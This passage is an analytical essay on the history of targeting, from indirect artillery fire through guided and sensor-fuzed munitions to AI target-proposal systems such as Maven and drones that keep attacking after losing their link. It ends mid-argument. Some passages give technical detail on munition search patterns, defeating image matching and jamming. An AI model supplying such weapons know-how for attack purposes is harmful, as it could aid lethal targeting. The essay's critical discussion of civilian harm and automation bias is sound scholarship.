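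A remote operator who authorises each shot also needs a working radio link. If an enemy jams it, the aircraft has to hold its fire unless commanders gave permission before take-off, as Eisenhower did for the Genie.

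## Artillery fire at targets the gun crew cannot see

Gun crews stopped seeing their targets half a century before fighter pilots did. In indirect fire, the gun stands behind a hill or a wood and somebody else watches the target. Callahan and Pachter, in *The Case for a Medium Towed Artillery Army Training Publication*, describe how both armies in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 began with direct fire, in which the crew aim at an enemy in view. The new quick-firing guns destroyed batteries that stood in the open, and by the end of the war both sides were using indirect fire.

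The gun crew handed the job of watching the target to another person rather than a machine. This observer sent back corrections, at first by flag and, by 1905, by telephone, according to *Indirect Fire* (2020).

### One fire mission

Suppose an observer reports the map position of an enemy battery, which is 3,000 metres east and 4,000 metres north of the guns. The range is 5,000 metres, and the direction is 36.9 degrees east of north.

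A gun crew can aim at a target they cannot see by pointing the gun at a known angle from a landmark they can see. In the 1890s, European guns began to carry a dial sight for this purpose. If a church spire stands due north of the gun and the enemy battery lies 36.9 degrees from that direction, the gunner sets 36.9 degrees on the dial, and the crew turn the gun until the spire appears in the sight. The barrel then points towards the battery.

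The barrel's elevation sets the range. Without air, the range would be the square of the shell's speed, times the sine of twice the elevation, divided by the acceleration of gravity. An American 105 mm howitzer of the Second World War fired its shell at 472 metres per second, which by this formula gives a maximum range of nearly 23 kilometres. Air resistance cut this to about 11 kilometres. Armies therefore fire test shells and print the results in range tables, with corrections for wind, temperature and barrel wear.

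The first shell usually misses. If the observer is looking due east and sees it burst 100 metres short, the next one must land 100 metres further east. The guns fire along a different line, so the crew must aim 60 metres further and 80 metres to the right. At a range of 5,000 metres, moving the shot 80 metres to the right means turning the guns 16 mils. Observers judge distance poorly, so they often ask for the next shell to land beyond the target, then keep halving the gap between the short and long shots. Once a shell lands close enough, the whole battery fires.

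A U.S. Marine Corps manual calls the observer the "eyes" of indirect fire and the fire direction centre its "brain". The observer finds and identifies the target and requests fire. Officers at the centre or above it decide whether to attack and with what. The centre converts the request into settings for the guns. The gun crew aim using these settings and do not need to know what they are shooting at.

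The U.S. Marine Corps' *Call for Indirect Fire*, a student handout, opens with a request from a patrol in Vietnam that had found an enemy battalion's camp. The patrol named a point already on the gunners' list, described the target as "voices in stream bed" and asked for one white phosphorus shell, whose smoke is easy to see. Everyone who then handled the request relied on what the patrol had heard.

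Artillerymen also learned to do without correcting shots. At Cambrai in November 1917, about 1,000 British guns opened fire together using only surveyed positions, weather reports and measurements of each gun's wear. The Germans got no warning from correcting shots, but the British had no chance to notice a wrong position before the main attack, a weakness that satellite-guided bombs later shared.

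### The anti-aircraft gun of 1944

An observer cannot correct fire onto an aircraft in this way, because the aircraft moves on before the next shell arrives. The V-1, a German pilotless flying bomb, flew at about 380 mph (170 metres per second). If a shell took eight seconds to reach it, the gun had to be aimed nearly 1,400 metres ahead of it.

Before the war, several soldiers did much of this work at a mechanical computer called a director. Each turned a handwheel to keep one pointer lined up with another. Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, calls these operators "human servomechanisms". By 1944 American equipment could replace most of them.

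The SCR-584 radar tracked the target with a beam that pointed slightly to one side of the dish's centre line and rotated around that line thirty times a second. The echo stayed constant when the target was on the line but grew and faded with each rotation when it was off the line, and the timing of these changes showed which way the motors should turn the dish. The radar could follow an aircraft to within a twentieth of a degree, or about four metres at a distance of five kilometres.

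The M-9, an electrical director from Bell Laboratories, calculated the target's speed from its changing position, predicted where it would be when the shell arrived, and sent the aiming angles to motors that moved the guns. Small tracking errors could cause large misses. If two positions measured one second apart are each wrong by 10 metres in opposite directions, the calculated speed is wrong by 20 metres per second, and a shell that flies for eight seconds misses by 160 metres. Measuring over ten seconds cuts the miss to 16 metres, but only if the target flies straight throughout. Bell Laboratories later built a director that compared the current position with a stored earlier one. It was about twice as accurate as the M-9, but the M-9 was already in production and the army never adopted the newer one.

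With an ordinary time fuze, the crew or a machine had to set the delay before firing. If the shell was travelling at 500 metres per second, an error of a tenth of a second moved the burst by 50 metres. The proximity fuze instead contained a tiny radio set that detected the echo from a nearby object and set off the shell. Alexander, in *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'*, cites an estimate that the proximity fuze was seven times as lethal to V-1s as the time fuze.

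### Guns against flying bombs

The first V-1s crossed the Channel on 13 June 1944. The anti-aircraft guns stood inland on the Kent Downs and at first destroyed less than a tenth of the bombs they engaged. Many crews still turned their heavy guns by hand, which was too slow for a target at 2,000 to 3,000 feet. Trees and buildings blocked the crews' view. They could fire only after identifying the target, and only if no fighter was chasing it.

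On 13 July Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences, ordered almost 1,000 guns and 23,000 people to the coast.

| Period in 1944 | V-1s the defences observed | Destroyed by guns | Guns' share of those observed | Destroyed by fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June – 15 July | 2,934 | 261 | 9% | 924 |
| 15 July – 5 September | 3,791 | 1,198 | 32% | 847 |

Alexander's text gives 824 fighter kills for the first period, but only 924 fits his total. The guns' success rate against the bombs they engaged rose each week after the move, from 17 per cent to 24, 27, 40, 55, 60 and finally 74.

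Mindell gives 343 and 1,286 gun kills for slightly different dates and credits both to automated guns. Automated guns can hardly account for all the kills in the first weeks, when many crews were turning their guns by hand. The later improvement had several causes. The new radars, fuzes and power-driven guns came into use as the crews gained a clear view over the sea, and engineers from the laboratory that developed the radar went from battery to battery, adjusting the equipment and training the crews.

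Hill's order also meant that crews no longer had to identify each target before firing. The new belt ran from 10,000 yards out to sea to 5,000 yards inland. Fighters had to stay above 5,000 feet over it, and all other aircraft above 10,000 feet. A low, fast object inside the belt was therefore almost certainly a flying bomb. Crews could fire at it at once, because people had already settled identification and authorisation when they drew the belt on a map.

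The crews still selected the target on the radar and loaded the guns. They tracked by eye when echoes from the ground hid a low target or the radar could not separate two close ones. Bell engineers and army officers who toured the batteries that summer reported that operators had to follow too many sources of information at once. Ivan Getting, who had helped design the SCR-584, wanted to remove people from the process. In April 1945 he told the US Navy that human operators guessed wrongly, reacted slowly and succumbed to "battle fever". Mindell thinks much of the trouble came instead from joining two machines that separate laboratories had designed. Bell's proposed remedy supports this view. It would have put the radar and optical controls at one station, so that an operator could switch between them without moving.

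The V-1 was also unusually well suited to this defence. The M-9 was designed for targets that flew straight and level, as a flying bomb always did, but bomber pilots soon learned not to fly that way. The fuze could not distinguish a V-1 from any other object. Malfunctioning shells sometimes shredded the tents of British airmen stationed in front of the heavy guns.

### Computers and firing tables

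A mistake in a calculation done in advance can affect every later shot. When engineers tracked 90 mm shells with an SCR-584 radar at a test site in Virginia, they found a significant error in the firing tables. Somebody had set the gears of the calculating machine incorrectly, and the manufacturer had built the resulting errors into all its M-7 directors.

Field artillery adopted electronic computers more slowly than anti-aircraft guns did, because its targets usually stayed still long enough for people to do the calculations. The U.S. Army's *Operation of Gun Direction Computer M18* (1964) is the manual for one of the first field artillery computers, known as FADAC. An operator entered the positions of the gun and target, the weather and the ammunition, and the computer calculated the settings for the gun.

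*Delivery of Fires*, a chapter on American artillery procedure, calls this calculation technical fire direction. It treats tactical fire direction, which is analysing a target and deciding how to attack it, as a separate task. FADAC did the technical part. Its successor TACFIRE helped with both, so it could recommend a unit and an amount of ammunition as well as an elevation. The steps remained the same whether people or computers carried them out. Under *FM 6-50*, another American manual, a battery's backup is either a lightweight computer or the old method of calculating by hand.

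### Locating guns from their shells

The sound of a hidden gun firing can reveal its position. In the First World War, armies recorded this sound with a row of microphones. If two microphones stand 1,500 metres apart and the sound reaches one a second later than the other, it has travelled about 340 metres further. The gun therefore lies on a line about 13 degrees to one side of straight ahead. A second pair of microphones gives another line, and the gun is where the lines cross.

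Radar also locates guns, by tracing a shell's path back to the ground. Suppose a radar detects a shell 1,000 metres up, climbing at 300 metres per second and moving forwards at the same speed. Ignoring air resistance, the shell left the ground 3.2 seconds earlier, about 950 metres back. If the gun stands on ground 100 metres higher than the map shows, the computed position is about 90 metres out.

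During the Second World War, crews used the SCR-584 radar to trace mortar shells back to their source. The American Firefinder radars, in service from around 1980, automatically detect a shell, track it for a few seconds and compute the gun's position. The machine therefore finds the target and does part of the work of identifying it, since a rising shell is strong evidence of a weapon where it came from. The radar doesn't show who else is there, so somebody has to consider that before firing back.

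### Guided shells and rockets

Better computing did little against tanks, because ordinary shells scatter and tanks move. Watts cites data from four wars in which artillery accounted for only about one per cent of destroyed tanks. After laser-guided bombs succeeded over Vietnam, the US Army built Copperhead, a 155 mm shell that homes in on a laser spot.

Copperhead had to survive being fired from a gun. A shell that reaches 900 metres per second over seven metres of barrel accelerates at nearly 6,000 g on average. The peak is much higher, and Watts puts it at about 20,000 g for modern shells fired to 40 or 50 kilometres. At that acceleration, a ten-gram component presses on its mounting like a 200-kilogram weight. A guided bomb rarely reaches 10 g before release. The grooves in a gun barrel also spin an ordinary shell more than 200 times a second, so a guided shell needs a ring that slips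 in the grooves and fins that unfold in flight.

These demands made Copperhead late and expensive. The contractor chose a soft steel and planned to harden it by heat treatment, but the treatment warped the housing. The Army had planned to buy 133,058 shells and got 24,845. The number fell by 81 per cent, but the total cost, adjusted for inflation, fell by only 17 per cent.

Copperhead was also hard to use. An observer three to five kilometres from the target had to hold the laser on it for the last part of the shell's flight. The observer was supposed to switch the laser on 20 seconds before impact, or at the moment of firing if the flight was shorter. The battery and the observer had to set the same pulse rate, and low cloud could hide the laser spot from the shell until it was too late to steer. Unlike a bomber crew, who can hold the laser from a moving aircraft, the observer was on the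 ground near the enemy, and a tank crew might detect the laser and shoot back.

American gunners fired only about 90 Copperheads in the 1991 Gulf War. After the fighting, one battalion fired four at a captured Iraqi tank, and all four fell short and skipped past it. The battalion later hit two trucks while a helicopter aimed the laser at them. Watts attributes part of the Army's lack of enthusiasm for the Copperhead to a tradition of firing large numbers of cheap shells at map coordinates. The Army did have that tradition, but the four misses were reason enough for a crew that had seen them to doubt the Copperhead.

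Excalibur is a 155 mm shell that steers by satellite to coordinates, so the observer can leave after reporting them. American troops first fired it in combat in Iraq in 2007. Guided rockets work the same way and are easier to build, because a rocket accelerates much more gently than a shell, but rocket units were slow to adopt guidance. By Watts's count, only about 15 per cent of the nearly 460 long-range ATACMS missiles that American forces fired in Iraq in 2003 had satellite guidance.

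Shells that steer to coordinates are again vulnerable to jamming. The confidential Ukrainian assessments that Khurshudyan and Horton described in *The Washington Post* in 2024 also covered Excalibur shells. The share that hit their targets fell below 10 per cent over several months, and Ukraine stopped using them.

A weapon steered through a cable needs neither a laser nor satellites. In a 1998 exercise, the US Army simulated a missile called EFOGM, which unreeled an optical fibre behind it so that an operator could see the target and steer. The simulated missile destroyed more tanks than any other weapon except the Apache helicopter, but the Army let the programme end. Since 2024, Russian and Ukrainian crews have steered explosive drones through similar fibres because a jammer cannot break the connection.

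### Drone observers in Ukraine

Artillery observers in Ukraine often sit in a cellar several kilometres from the target and watch it through a small drone's camera. Like the observer with a telephone in 1905, they find and identify the target, report its position and correct the aim after the first shell lands. But they can see over hills and are harder to kill, and losing a drone matters less than losing an observer.

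Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute reported in 2022 that Russian guns could open fire three to five minutes after a drone found a target, but needed about half an hour when the information came from other sources, such as intercepted radio signals. A truck moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 1.5 to 2.5 kilometres in three to five minutes and 15 kilometres in half an hour, so slower targeting is useful mainly against targets that stay still.

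Ukrainian programmers wrote GIS Arta to shorten the delay between the report of a target and the order to fire. The software takes a target's position and proposes the gun, mortar or rocket launcher best placed to hit it, which led journalists to compare it to a taxi app. *The Times* reported in May 2022 that it had cut the process from 20 minutes to one. Such accounts come from the software's makers and users, and they leave out the shell's flight, which may add most of another minute. A twentyfold gain is still plausible, because the old process consisted largely of people passing messages up and down a chain of headquarters. The software took over matching weapons to targets, but it did not find the targets, and an officer could still refuse to fire.

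### Software that proposes targets

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, uses software to do some of the observer's work. Its main product is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how computer-vision models search satellite pictures and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. A person checks the label and selects a target. The system then ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by factors such as time, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. In 2024 the American command for the Middle East was feeding the system data from 179 sources.

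Much of this came from artillerymen. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, under a field artillery officer, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. However, the corps was firing at practice targets, and nobody was trying to deceive it. In a later exercise, according to the US Department of War, a rocket-launcher unit received targeting data through Maven while training to load its launcher on to a transport aircraft.

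Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 decisions an hour, choosing or dismissing a target each time. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* calculates this as one decision every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people share the work equally, each has 72 seconds per decision. If every decision needs two of them, each has 36 seconds. A single commander who had to approve every decision would have 3.6 seconds for each. The time to think therefore depends as much on who must agree as on the software.

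*Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’* (Jones and Kinsella, 2026) places the system in a long history of attempts to shorten the time from finding a target to striking it. CSIS credits it with helping American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. That averages one every 86 seconds, but planners normally pick many first-day targets well ahead, so the average is a poor measure of how quickly forces went from detecting a target to firing on it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, has said that work which once took hours or days now takes seconds. Vision of Humanity says this appears to confirm that the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour has been met, but Cooper was describing how long "processes" take, not the number of decisions.

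### How closely people check

The boxes need checking because, in tests described in *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, the software identified objects correctly only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the corps's analysts. Most of the training pictures showed deserts, and the software did worse elsewhere. These figures are some years old, and newer models are probably better.

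CSIS maintains that the system speeds up decisions without any loss of judgement, because people validate the labels. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt this, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. They also insist on separating systems that process intelligence from those that recommend targets. The distinction matters for checking because an analyst can compare the label "truck" with the picture but cannot see from it whether the driver is a soldier.

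Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that militaries chain such systems together, so each one builds on the errors of the last. If three stages are each right 90 per cent of the time and fail independently, all three are right only 73 per cent of the time. A person at the end of the chain can catch the mistake only by checking the original evidence.

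In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli intelligence officers had used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His anonymous sources, describing their own work, said that they spent about 20 seconds checking each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male, although they knew that the program was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli military denied that it let software identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence.

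Most of the American evidence concerns single strikes. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes one from October 2019, during the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven correctly detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two farm workers, and a third man lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. If the men were civilians, as the survivor says, the error was in identifying them as a threat. Shabibi's account does not show what the commander checked before calling in the attack.

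In *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version of the investigation published by the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi also finds that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there in December 2017. American strike policy in Somalia changed in the same year, so the rise cannot be attributed to the software, but it is evidence against the claim that the software made strikes safer. The evidence from the war with Iran is even weaker. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that a strike on a school in Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This is an informed opinion about the risk and does not show that software proposed the school as a target.

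Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the American command for the Middle East, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to identify targets for a series of American strikes in Iraq in February 2024. Airwars reports that the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When investigators asked about AI's role, the command replied that it "did not know", according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). Commanders cannot work out how often human review catches a mistake unless they record which targets the software proposed and which ones people rejected.

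## Munitions that search for their own targets

Software such as Maven proposes targets for a person to choose from, but some munitions select their own. They fly or fall into an area that a person has chosen, compare what their sensors detect with a stored description, and attack whatever matches it.

The user of a searching munition chooses an area, a time and a class of object, such as any tank in a certain valley during the next few minutes, and may never learn which tank the munition hit. A Sparrow crew, by contrast, chose the one aircraft that the missile followed. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that the vast majority of guided weapons still attack targets that people assign, and that only a few missiles receive an area and a type of target instead. An AIM-120 that has stopped receiving updates can end up searching for a target in much the same way by accident.

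The user is in effect predicting that nothing else in the area will fit the description during the search. That prediction gets riskier with a larger area, a longer search or a looser description. At a 2016 expert meeting of the International Committee of the Red Cross, one speaker argued that weapons with fewer limits on area, search time and target description would be harder to use in compliance with the laws of war.

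### Homing on radars

The seeker of an anti-radiation missile picks out a radar by its signals. Each type of radar transmits on certain frequencies, in pulses of a certain length and spacing. If a radar sends 1,000 pulses a second, for example, the seeker can ignore pulses that don't arrive a thousandth of a second apart. Before launch, the crew choose a type of radar or a particular radar they have detected. The missile then searches the area within its seeker's view as it flies, which can be many kilometres of country.

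Radar operators can defend themselves against a missile that homes in on radar signals by switching off their radars, as North Vietnamese crews learned to do against the Shrike, which American aircraft carried from 1965. The later HARM stores the radar's position and keeps flying towards it if the signal stops, though less accurately. According to Benjamin Lambeth of the RAND Corporation, NATO crews fired at least 743 HARMs over Yugoslavia in 1999, but NATO confirmed the destruction of only three of the 25 mobile SA-6 missile batteries. The HARMs still protected the bombers, because operators could not guide missiles with their radars switched off.

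Israel built the Harpy to wait for radars to switch on. It is a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until a target appears and then dives into it. Before launch, people give it a route, the area in which it may attack, and sometimes an order of priority among types of radar. If the preferred radars do not transmit, it moves on to the others. The newest version, the Harpy NG, can loiter for nine hours, so a person who launches one at dawn may be deciding to attack a radar that its crew will not switch on until the afternoon.

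A radar's signal can reveal its type but not who owns it or who is nearby. In March 2003 an American F-16 pilot fired a HARM at what he took for an enemy radar near Najaf in Iraq. The radar belonged to an American Patriot battery, and the missile wrecked it but hurt nobody. A missile can also lose its target. In April 1999 a HARM fired during the campaign over Yugoslavia hit a house in a suburb of Sofia, in neighbouring Bulgaria.

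The Harop, a successor to the Harpy, also has cameras and a data link, so an operator can choose a target by eye and call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. Azerbaijan used Harops against Armenian forces in April 2016 and hit six targets, including a bus full of volunteers, reportedly with an operator in control. Boulanin and Verbruggen identified only four loitering munitions in service that could find and attack targets alone, all of them Israeli, and armies seemed to reserve that mode for air-defence radars. This restriction makes sense because a bus, unlike an air-defence radar, emits no signal that identifies it as military.

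### Shells that search as they fall

A howitzer crew load and fire a BONUS shell like any other 155 mm shell, at targets up to 35 kilometres away. Near the target it releases two submunitions, each with its own sensors and warhead. *155 BONUS Sensor Fuzed Munitions* (Gerhardsson, 2002), a manufacturer's briefing, describes their descent. Small uneven wings make each submunition spin 15 times a second as it falls at 45 metres per second. Its infrared sensors point down at an angle, so from a height of 175 metres they sweep a circle on the ground with a radius of 100 metres.

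The submunition falls 3 metres with each turn, and the radius of the circle it scans shrinks by 3 × 100 ÷ 175, or 1.7 metres. A tank is about twice as wide as that, so it cannot fit in the gap between two turns. The submunition scans about 32,000 square metres, more than four football pitches, in just under four seconds.

When the sensors detect something that matches a vehicle, the warhead detonates immediately. The explosion shapes a metal plate into a slug that flies at more than 2 kilometres per second and reaches a vehicle 200 metres away in a tenth of a second. If nothing matches, the submunition destroys itself when it hits the ground or its time runs out.

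The German SMArt 155 also carries two submunitions, which hang from parachutes. *Rocket Artillery in Future Scenarios, First Answer* (Wich, 2007) gives a starting height of 150 metres and a search area of up to 35,000 square metres. SMArt adds a small radar and a radiometer, which measures the faint radio waves that all objects give off or reflect. Metal reflects the cold sky, so a tank looks cold to the radiometer even if its engine is warm. The radiometer should therefore rule out a bonfire that could pass an infrared test.

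The gunners decide where and when the search begins, but engineers wrote the description of a target years earlier. Both submunitions fire at the first object that matches that description, without comparing several candidates to pick the best.

Gerhardsson reports a test of 25 BONUS submunitions that each had a target within reach. Nineteen detected the target and 16 hit it. Three others fired at false targets, about one in seven of all those that fired, and the remaining three found nothing and destroyed themselves. The maker's simulation had predicted four false alarms, so this was ordinary performance. Janes' *New serial production of SMArt 155 slated for 2024* quotes the manufacturer's dud rate of less than 1 per cent, but that rate counts submunitions that fail to explode, not those that hit the wrong thing.

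The US Army first used a shell of this kind, SADARM, in Iraq in 2003. The Third Infantry Division called it "more lethal than originally thought" in its after-action report but gave no count of shells fired or vehicles hit. Ukrainian gunners have fired both BONUS and SMArt since 2022. BAE Systems, which makes BONUS with a French partner, announced another order from Sweden in 2025.

### A shell fired at a moving column

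Suppose a drone observer sees armoured vehicles driving along a road at 25 mph, or about 11 metres per second. The gun crew take 60 seconds to fire, and the shell flies for another 60. By the time it releases its submunitions, the vehicles have moved 1,340 metres. Each submunition searches only 100 metres in any direction, so the gunners have to aim at a stretch of road the column has not yet reached.

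If the vehicles slow to 23 mph just after the report, the leading one will be 107 metres short of the aim point, just outside the circle. If they stop, the shell will search empty road more than a kilometre ahead of them. Gunners can allow for small errors in the estimated speed by aiming at the middle of a long column. If the vehicles are 50 metres apart, about four will be inside the circle at any moment.

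Other traffic is harder to allow for. A civilian vehicle at the same speed takes 18 seconds to cross the 200-metre circle. If one passes every 30 seconds in each direction on average, the circle contains an average of 2 × 18 ÷ 30, or 1.2, vehicles at any moment. If the vehicles arrive independently, the chance that at least one is there when the search begins is 1 − e^(−1.2), or 70 per cent. On a quiet road with one every five minutes each way, the chance falls to 11 per cent.

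Some civilian vehicles would fail the matching test, but a heavy lorry with a hot engine resembles an armoured vehicle more than a small car does. The observer would also have to look well beyond the aim point, because a vehicle moving at this speed could be up to 1.4 kilometres from it at the time of the report and still be inside the circle when the shell opens. The observer cannot stop the submunitions if a bus appears after the gun has fired.

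Gunners usually need to fire more than one shell. In Gerhardsson's desert simulations, they needed six to twelve for an even chance of destroying 30 per cent of a group of targets. Twelve shells carry 24 submunitions, which could search up to three-quarters of a square kilometre if their search areas did not overlap. A vehicle that the first shells set on fire may also attract submunitions from later shells.

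### Missiles that compare shapes

Brimstone is a British missile that a fighter can launch at vehicles from several miles away. Its radar has a wavelength of a few millimetres, short enough to show some of a vehicle's shape. In its original mode, the operator judges whether friendly forces or civilians are in the area, then programs the area's limits, the missile's height and a minimum flight time, but does not choose a particular target. On arrival, the missile compares each radar echo with stored signatures. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, it attacks only armoured vehicles and reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings. Missiles fired together can also spread themselves across several targets.

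British planners wanted Brimstone for stopping massed Soviet tanks, but the Royal Air Force received it in March 2005, when British forces were fighting insurgents. Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* explains that a school bus full of children looks much the same to the missile's radar as a pickup truck full of insurgents. This seems to contradict the claim that Brimstone can recognise a bus. The rules of engagement required a person to watch the target until impact, so crews could not use the missile. Even if it had identified armour perfectly, that would have helped little, because the insurgents drove ordinary vehicles. A target description that included their pickups would also have included farmers' pickups.

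The air force therefore added a laser seeker, so that a crew member could steer the missile away if a child ran into the road, as with a laser-guided bomb. CSIS dates the urgent request to 2007, while Army Technology dates it to May 2008. The RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone* dates the missile's first operational use to 2009.

Brimstone kept its original fire-and-forget mode after laser guidance was added. The *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2023), from the manufacturer MBDA, lists laser guidance alone for stationary targets that reflect little radar, laser and radar together for fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings, and fire-and-forget for attacking several targets at once. In September 2011 two British Tornado crews fired more than 20 of the older radar-only missiles at a column of vehicles near Sebha, in the Libyan desert, and the Ministry of Defence reported seven or eight destroyed. The Royal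 Air Force had been unable to use this mode in Afghan towns, but accepted it against a military column in the desert, where there were far fewer other things the missiles could hit.

Norway's Naval Strike Missile applies a similar test to ships. Its operators turn photographs into three-dimensional infrared models, and the missile compares images from its heat-sensing camera with these models. Kongsberg, the manufacturer, says the probability of an attack on a civilian ship is close to zero. Gubrud (2015), a critic of autonomous weapons, argues that no such test can be certain. The computer scores how well an image matches, and engineers must set the passing score below 100 per cent because the missile would otherwise never hit a target.

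How often a match is wrong depends on what else is in the area, as with silent aircraft over Iraq in 1991. Suppose a missile accepts 95 per cent of enemy warships and 1 per cent of other ships. In an area with two warships and 48 other ships, it will accept on average 1.9 warships and 0.48 other ships, so about one match in five is wrong. With only two other ships in the area, the share of wrong matches falls to about 1 per cent. Kongsberg's figure may be right for a missile sent against a fleet in open water, but it cannot hold everywhere someone might use the missile.

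A higher passing score prevents some wrong attacks but makes the missile fail to recognise more real targets. An enemy can exploit this by changing how a target looks. Russian crews have laid car tyres across the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, the American official who described Maven's role in the 2024 strikes, said that year that the tyres made it harder for image-matching software to recognise an aircraft.

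If a target can move, a missile has to find it again even when an operator chose it in advance. Britton, Manchanda and Salmond, of the British research company QinetiQ, treat this as a problem in its own right. By the time a long-range missile arrives, several similar vehicles may be closer to the reported position than the one the operator chose.

### Tested and dropped

The United States developed several searching weapons that it never put into service. Assault Breaker, which began in 1978, was a plan to destroy Soviet tank units behind the front before they could join the battle. An airborne radar, Pave Mover, would find the tank columns, and missiles would scatter submunitions over them. One type of submunition, Skeet, scanned the ground with an infrared sensor, much as BONUS later did. The system hit stationary targets in tests in New Mexico, but the moving columns it was meant to destroy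 were harder to hit.

No one fielded the whole Assault Breaker system, but parts of it survived. Joint STARS, a radar aircraft of the kind the planners had imagined, entered service in 1997. The Air Force packed Skeets into a bomb, and in April 2003 a B-52 crew dropped several of these bombs on an Iraqi armoured column. The full system depended on an aircraft, a missile and a submunition working together, which was a great deal to build and pay for at once. Distrust of searching munitions cannot explain why it ended, since the Air Force went on to use them.

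The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was a small cruise missile designed to search 50 square kilometres with a laser scanner. The scanner measured the shapes of objects, and software compared them with stored models of missile launchers, air-defence vehicles and tanks. The Air Force had good reason to want it after the 1991 Gulf War, when pilots claimed to have destroyed about 100 mobile missile launchers but researchers could not later confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. A swarm of searching munitions might have caught the launchers in the few minutes they spent in the open.

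Watts thinks LOCAAS ended mainly because senior officers did not want to leave attack decisions to software. His best evidence is that the Air Force insisted on a data link to keep a person in the loop, although the programme was meant to show that the munition could work alone. The enemy could also jam the link. He reports that the recognition software did surprisingly well. The expected price rose from $33,000 to about $75,000, which was still much less than the price of a large cruise missile.

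Other writers provide less evidence than they seem to. Boulanin and Verbruggen also call the controversy over autonomy a key reason for cancelling such projects, but they cite Watts for the Air Force's reluctance. Gubrud mentions concerns about reliability, controllability and legality but doesn't document them. He dates the cancellation to 2005, while Boulanin and Verbruggen say the project ran until 2007.

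The officers' caution also had a technical basis, because the number of false matches grows with the area searched. A general could reasonably accept Skeet but refuse LOCAAS, which searched a much larger area. The 25 BONUS submunitions in Gerhardsson's test covered at most 0.8 square kilometres and produced three false alarms, or nearly four per square kilometre. At that rate, a LOCAAS would meet almost 190 false targets in its 50 square kilometres. Its laser scanner should have been far better than an infrared sensor, but even with only one false match per 100 square kilometres, a LOCAAS that searched its whole area without finding a real target would have a 39 per cent chance of finding a false one.

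The Army's Loitering Attack Munition, a relative of LOCAAS that soldiers would launch from a box on the ground, is weaker evidence that distrust of autonomy ended such programs. Watts only asks whether that distrust led to its cancellation, and he notes that Army budget papers showed concern about its cost. The box was also meant to hold a second missile, which flew to a target that a person had chosen. The Army cancelled that missile too, in 2010, after it missed in four of six test shots and its estimated price reached $466,000. Price and performance were enough to end a missile that raised no worries about autonomy, so they are probably enough to explain the loss of the loitering munition.

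### Drones that lose their radio link

Most small attack drones in Ukraine carry a camera, and a pilot flies them into the target by radio. The link often fails in the last few hundred metres, where the jammers are closest and the ground begins to block the signal. Developers on both sides have therefore written software for this last stretch. The pilot marks a vehicle on screen, the software follows that part of the picture from one frame to the next, and the drone keeps flying towards the vehicle even if the link fails.

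At 20 metres per second, a drone takes 25 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, and nobody can call it off if its link to the operator is lost. It is still closer to a Sidewinder than to a Harpy, because a person chose the target vehicle. But if that vehicle disappears behind trees and the software resumes with a similar one, the software has chosen the new target.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that guidance software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs about seven drones per hit without the software and fewer than one and a half with it. The figures come from people who build and use the drones, so they may overstate the improvement, but they explain the demand for the software. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits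 by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases and attacked the bombers there. It said that some of the drones lost their signal, used artificial intelligence to continue along their planned routes, and detonated on reaching their assigned aircraft. People had already chosen the bases, the type of aircraft and where on the aircraft to strike, and few civilian objects on a military airfield look like a bomber.

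There is less evidence of drones that choose their own targets. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites reports from 2023 and 2024 that Ukrainian loitering munitions had attacked without human approval in the final stage. That wording covers both a drone that finishes an attack on a marked vehicle and one that finds its own target. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published its examination of a Russian drone, the V2U, and said the drone could search for and select targets by itself. The examiners found a powerful Nvidia processor inside, which makes the claim plausible, but they cannot tell from wreckage how often Russian crews let the drone choose.

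## How this history is used in the dispute over autonomous weapons

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Most participating governments want new binding rules. Some governments that don't want such rules point to older weapons and argue that autonomous ones only continue what armies have done for a century.

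### The continuity argument

Set out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Since the Russo-Japanese War, gun crews have routinely fired at targets they cannot see.
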